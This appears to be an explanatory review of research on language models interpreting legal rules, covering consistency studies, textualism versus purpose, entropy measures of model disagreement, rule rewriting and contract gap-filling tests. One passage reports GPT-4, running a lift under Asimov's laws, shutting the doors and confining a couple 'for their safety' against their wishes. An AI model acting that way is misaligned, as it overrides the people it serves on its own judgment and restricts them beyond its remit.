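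In a follow-up that Purushothama and colleagues describe, Petersen and others collected new human judgments and tested GPT-5. When GPT-5 reasoned before answering, its answers were relatively consistent across forms of the question but still did not track people's closely. *Speaking of Language* (2026) similarly reports that, in results so far, the leading commercial models are less sensitive to wording than smaller ones and agree with people to some extent, but still give some implausible answers.

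So inconsistency seems to be the easier fault to fix. This is only partly reassuring, because a consistently wrong model is harder to catch than an inconsistent one. An office can detect inconsistency by asking the same question twice, but to detect a consistent error it needs to know what people think, and for delivery robots it would have to ask people.

Models may still give inconsistent answers to longer legal questions. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme gave commercial models summaries of real cases and asked which side should win. According to Purushothama and colleagues, the answers varied even when the model and the prompt stayed the same. Deciding who should win a case takes many more steps than deciding what one word covers, so there are more chances to make a mistake. The number of steps in a permit decision usually falls between the two.

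### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Defenders of Newsom's idea can point to a study by Eric Martínez, who compared GPT-4 with judges, lawyers and laypeople on disputes about ordinary meaning that American courts had already decided. GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the disputes, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear. Martínez concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as the courts had.

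Purushothama and colleagues accept that these figures are consistent with their own. They think a judge should hesitate to rely on a system that is wrong about a fifth of the time, with no reliable way to tell when. Martínez's comparison is fairer in one respect, because the alternative to a model is a judge, who can also misjudge how other people talk. But the model and the judge could be wrong about different cases, so it would make more sense for an official to form her own view first, then look harder at the cases where the model's answer differs from hers.

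Pruss and Allen object on other grounds. They argue that even if a model could report public understanding accurately, this would not settle what a law means. In their view, deciding how a legal word applies always involves a judgment about what the law ought to cover, and a survey of the public gives that judgment no democratic authority. In the park case, if 60% of residents called the robot a vehicle, they would be reporting how they use the word, not voting on whether to ban the robot.

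A textualist can answer that the authority belongs to the council, and the poll is only evidence of what the council's words conveyed. This seems right when the result is lopsided. If 95% of people call a motorcycle a vehicle, the council communicated a ban on motorcycles. At 60%, it communicated no clear answer, and a reader who follows the majority is choosing one for it. An office that uses a model this way should therefore ask for the estimated share of people, rather than just a yes or no, and treat anything near the middle as unsettled.

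Waldon and colleagues suggest using a model to find arguments that a judge has overlooked, without accepting its answer on trust. They also recommend that anyone who relies on a model use several models and several prompts, record the exact version and settings, and check specific claims independently. They prefer openly published models because a company can change a commercial chatbot at any time, after which nobody can repeat the test. A permit office has a further reason to prefer open models, since it may have to show how the model reached its reading if an applicant appeals six months later.

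### When the wording and the purpose disagree

Fuller's war-memorial truck violates the words of the ban but probably not its purpose. The van-sized walking machine might do the reverse. Psychologists and philosophers have asked people to judge many cases like these.

In *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2020), Noel Struchiner, Ivar Hannikainen and Guilherme Almeida gave people rules and varied separately whether someone's conduct violated a rule's wording and whether it defeated the rule's purpose. People considered both when deciding whether someone had broken the rule, but they gave more weight to the wording. Those who answered quickly gave purpose more weight than those who had time to reflect.

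Hannikainen and a larger group of researchers repeated the experiment for *Coordination and Expertise Foster Legal Textualism* (2022). People in all fifteen countries they studied tended to follow the letter of the rule, though how strongly varied a good deal, and lawyers followed it more than laypeople. Players also moved towards the literal reading in a game that rewarded two people for giving the same verdict without talking to each other. They may have disagreed about a rule's purpose, but each could guess that the other would read the same words.

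That result gives textualists a better argument than a survey of opinions would. Clerks, wardens and permit applicants also need to predict each other's readings without discussing every case, and the wording is the one thing they all have. But the experiment shows only that the letter of a rule helps people agree, and they could agree on a reading that the council would have rejected.

Brian Flanagan, Almeida and others found in 2023 that people's moral views also affect whether they think someone broke a rule. Participants were more willing to depart from the literal reading when they approved or disapproved of the outcome or the person, and less willing after they had time to think. Some of people's willingness to look past the text may be sympathy for the person in the story, so it may offer only limited support for purposivism.

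José Luiz Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan then gave cases like these to people and models in *Evidence of Conceptual Mastery in the Application of Rules by Large Language Models* (2025). All the models reproduced the human pattern, even on scenarios written after their training had ended, so they could not have been repeating published results. In a second experiment, the prompt described either time pressure or an enforced delay. Gemini Pro and Claude 3 changed their answers much as people do, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not.

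The models that reacted to the sentence about a deadline were probably imitating how people decide, or write about deciding, in a hurry, since the sentence doesn't give a model any less time to compute. If a manager adds a line to the prompt about the backlog of applications, hoping for shorter answers, the model may also weigh the ordinance's purpose differently.

These experiments give some support to textualism as a description of how people treat rules, and suggest that models have learned the same habit, but they can't show that the habit is correct. When a council bans vehicles, the legal question is which reading the courts would accept. In Australia, for example, a statute requires readers to prefer the reading that fits the law's purpose.

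### Measuring disagreement between models

One model might admit the robot while another refuses it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure such disagreement and two ways to reduce it.

They use entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of answers is. For a rule $C$ and a scenario $s$, it is

$$D_C(s) = -\sum_{y} P(y)\,\log_2 P(y)$$

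where $y$ stands for each possible verdict and $P(y)$ is the share of readers who gave it. The base-2 logarithm keeps the score between 0 and 1 when there are two possible verdicts. If all five readers agree, the score is 0. If they split 3–2, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and

$$D = -(0.6\log_2 0.6 + 0.4\log_2 0.4) \approx 0.442 + 0.529 = 0.971$$

A 4–1 split scores 0.722. One dissenter out of five therefore takes the measure most of the way to its maximum.

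He and colleagues took 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and reworded them as requirements, such as "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". They then asked five openly published models (two versions of Qwen, two of Gemma and one of Llama) whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied.

For 20 of the 56 rules, the models failed to agree in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, one about universal equality and one about wanting only humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85%. These rules are vaguer than most ordinances, and it is hard to judge whether a reply about spreadsheets, for example, follows a rule that it "must clearly recognize a right to universal equality". A ban on vehicles should produce less disagreement. But official mandates also contain phrases such as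 "in the public interest", and models may also disagree about how to apply those.

He et al. treat the score as an estimate of how ambiguous the rule is. The score can also rise because one of the models reads badly. It can be too low because four of the five models came from two families, and models from the same family may make the same mistakes.

#### Which way models lean

The researchers also tested how each model reads rules by default. They asked for a verdict three times: with no advice on method, with an instruction to read the rule narrowly, and with an instruction to read it broadly. They liken the narrow instruction to textualism and the broad one to purposivism. When the two instructions led to opposite verdicts, the researchers checked which verdict the model gave without advice.

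All five models favoured the broad reading on average. They always chose it for rules about minimising existential risks and supporting life and liberty. Most models read a few other rules more narrowly, including one against harming non-Western cultural traditions. Of ten more specific instructions adapted from the canons, the one telling readers not to add cases the text omits was furthest from the models' defaults.

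He and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The first law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, which can justify almost any interference if a reader takes "harm" and "inaction" broadly enough. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a lockdown for a deadly virus, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their safety. It let them out only later, when it judged that holding them longer would do more harm than good.

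Models may follow clear words closely but read vague ones expansively. That would explain why they lean toward broad readings in one experiment but, like people, give more weight to a rule's wording than to its purpose in another. Nunes and colleagues used rules whose wording and purpose conflicted. The rules in He and colleagues' study often have no precise wording to follow, and a narrow reading of "minimize existential risks" is hard even to state.

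A model that reads rules broadly can hurt permit applicants by applying the ban to more machines, or help them by applying the maintenance exemption to more machines. Textualists have the most reason to worry about a default towards broad readings, because they want a statute to apply only to what its words cover.

#### Naming a method

The first remedy is to tell every model how to interpret the rules. He and colleagues chose the five rules that had divided the panel most and tested them on 5,000 conversations, using the narrow instruction, the broad one and the ten based on canons. For each rule, disagreement was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few reduced it on the rule about humanity's benefit.

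This supports having an office choose a method and write it into the prompt, which all the legal schools could accept. It doesn't show which method to choose, because five models told to read narrowly may agree with each other more than five given no instruction, and so may five told to read broadly.

An office should be careful about offering a short list of permitted methods, because a shorter list doesn't guarantee more agreement. If nine out of ten methods lead to the same verdict, the entropy of the verdicts is 0.47. If the office then cuts the list to two and keeps the one that led to a different verdict, the entropy rises to 1.

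#### Rewriting the rule

The second remedy is to change the text. To do this, He and colleagues used one model as the judge and gave it the twelve instructions in turn, creating twelve readers. A smaller model proposed new versions of a rule, and the researchers kept the version the twelve readers disagreed on least. In a variant, they trained the smaller model to write such versions, rewarding it for agreement among the readers and for staying close to the original wording.

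The rule "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity" had an average entropy of 0.413 over 5,000 conversations. The revised rule, "Your response must prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity", averaged 0.033, which looks like an impressive improvement. If twelve readers split eleven to one, the entropy is 0.414. The original rule's average is therefore about what it would be if one reader dissented in every conversation, and the revised rule's is about what it would be if one dissented in one conversation in twelve.

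Another of their revisions shows how this can happen. The original rule required replies to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new one only forbids replies that "promote or condone" them, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A recipe for onion soup does nothing to oppose torture, so a strict reader might mark it as a violation of the original rule while a relaxed one would let it pass. Under the revision, neither would have reason to object. Much of the new agreement probably comes from ordinary conversations like this one.

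The revised rule may well be better, but it requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that edits can subtly alter a rule's meaning. They had seven people compare the old and new versions of revisions the researchers selected, and most saw no substantial change. The trained model's incentive to stay close to the original protects the meaning less well, because it depends on how many characters change, and adding "not" can reverse a rule's requirement by changing very few.

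Their most important caveat is that consistency does not guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended. For example, "No object on wheels may enter the park" would produce almost perfect agreement among models but would shut out wheelchairs. "No car may enter the park" would produce nearly as much agreement but would admit motorcycles. An office could not tell from agreement alone that both are bad substitutes for what the council enacted.

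### Statutes that a model half remembers

Applying a statute also requires finding the right provision, following its cross-references and keeping track of its exceptions. Researchers have tested these skills mainly with tax law, where many questions have a definite answer. In a standard set of problems called SARA, the model receives sections of the US tax code and a short invented case, and must decide, for example, whether one person can claim another as a dependant or how much tax somebody owes.

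Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme tested GPT-3 on these problems in 2023. It beat the best earlier systems but made clear errors, and its recall of the real tax code was imperfect. The researchers then wrote simple statutes that GPT-3 could not have seen before, and it did poorly even on straightforward questions about them.

Today's models are far stronger and should have much less trouble with simple invented statutes. The risk that a model will rely on memory is likely to last longer, because it comes from knowing a lot of law. A model has probably read hundreds of park ordinances. If this town's ordinance has an unusual exception, or lacks a usual one, the model may apply the typical version without noticing. An office could easily test for this by changing one clause in a copy of its own ordinance, for example so that handcarts need a permit on Sundays, and checking whether the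 model's decisions change accordingly.

### Tests with a known answer

Most of these studies compare models with survey respondents or with each other. James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue that no experiment could do better, because there is no accessible source of truth about what a legal text means. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) reply with an experiment on contracts. They took real, signed contracts, hid a term in each, and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Because they knew the hidden term, they could mark the answers right or wrong.

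One contract was between a touring rapper and the agency that booked his shows. Arbel and Hoffman invented a dispute in which he slipped and fell shortly before a concert and had to cancel. Readers chose from four answers about whether the agency could keep its commission. The right answer was that it could, because the hidden clause entitled the agency to the commission unless its own gross negligence caused the cancellation.

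Laypeople picked the right answers about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Lawyers were right 59% of the time and language models 88%. The models also did well on more than a hundred other recent contracts. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote terms in a contract to favour the other side, the models' predictions changed accordingly, so they were not based only on what contracts usually contain.

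These results are the best support for the view that a reader can infer an unstated aim from a text just as they can from other evidence. They also matter for textualism, whose supporters often assume that a text gives little guidance on points it doesn't address. If the rest of a document reveals so much about a missing clause, a reader can infer much more about a particular point than the words on it state, without consulting speeches or private emails.

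Arbel and Hoffman estimate that about two-thirds of the models' success at inferring hidden contract terms came from general expectations about how such deals work, and one-third from the language of the particular contract. The models were almost always right when the hidden term was commercially normal and about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual, which was still better than any group of people. The unusual terms are the better test of whether a model can work out what particular parties wanted, because knowing the trade is nearly enough to infer the normal ones.

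The models also tended to make the same mistakes. They consistently got one of the three main contracts wrong, which concerned a tea company's order for bottles. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that consulting several models gives a court less independent confirmation than it might seem to. Their finding illustrates He and colleagues' caveat that a panel can agree completely, with an entropy of zero, and still be wrong.

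There are good reasons to doubt that the 88% figure applies to statutes. Parties who write down a term may leave traces of it elsewhere. For example, another section of the rapper's contract stated that a cancellation would not affect the agency's right to commission. A term that nobody wrote leaves fewer traces. Arbel and Hoffman also say their results reveal little about gaps that the parties left because they disagreed or did not want a court to fill them. Legislatures leave many such gaps. Courts also generally agree that they should carry out what the parties to a contract intended, but they still disagree about whether to do the same for legislators when reading a statute.

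### The test still missing

None of these experiments compares a model's reading with what a public institution later said it had meant. Arbel and Hoffman think their method might extend to statutes, and a permit office could begin with definitions, since many ordinances define their own terms. Researchers could collect a few hundred ordinances that define "vehicle", hide the definitions, and ask a model how likely each ordinance is to cover bicycles, handcarts or mobility scooters. They could then check the model's answers against the hidden definitions, which carry the councils' authority.

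Definitions would not test the harder skill of applying a text to something its drafters never considered. Testing that requires questions that institutions answered after they came up. Legislative overrides of court rulings are one source, though only the minority that restore an earlier meaning would count. Agencies' written replies about their own rules may be better, since they are more numerous and often come from the people who wrote the rule. The replies must date from after the model's training or come from sources too obscure to have been included in it. For example, a model trained on accounts of Lilly Ledbetter's case could recall what Congress thought of the Supreme Court's ruling without having to infer it.

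The model should give a probability that handcarts are banned, and researchers can score it by squaring the difference between that probability and the correct answer, which is 1 if the definition bans them and 0 if it doesn't. If the model answers 0.1 and handcarts are banned, it scores $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$. If they aren't banned, it scores 0.01. Lower scores are better, so this method heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25, a simple baseline for a model to beat.

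Researchers could then compare the theories directly by telling the same model to follow the ordinary meaning of the words, to reconstruct the purpose, or to weigh possible aims by probability, and seeing which instruction brings its answer closest to the institution's own. Textualists would object that an institution's later answer isn't the law, and for a court they might be right. The comparison would still show which method best predicts what an institution wants, which nobody knows yet.

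Some of the questions should be ones the institution said it had left for someone else to decide. The right response is to refer them to that decision-maker, and a model that always gives a confident reading should lose marks. Researchers should also run the test without the ordinance, giving the model only the type of rule and the size of the town, to see how much it gains from reading the text. They should report results for the unusual ordinances separately, because a model could do well on all the others just by knowing what most towns do.
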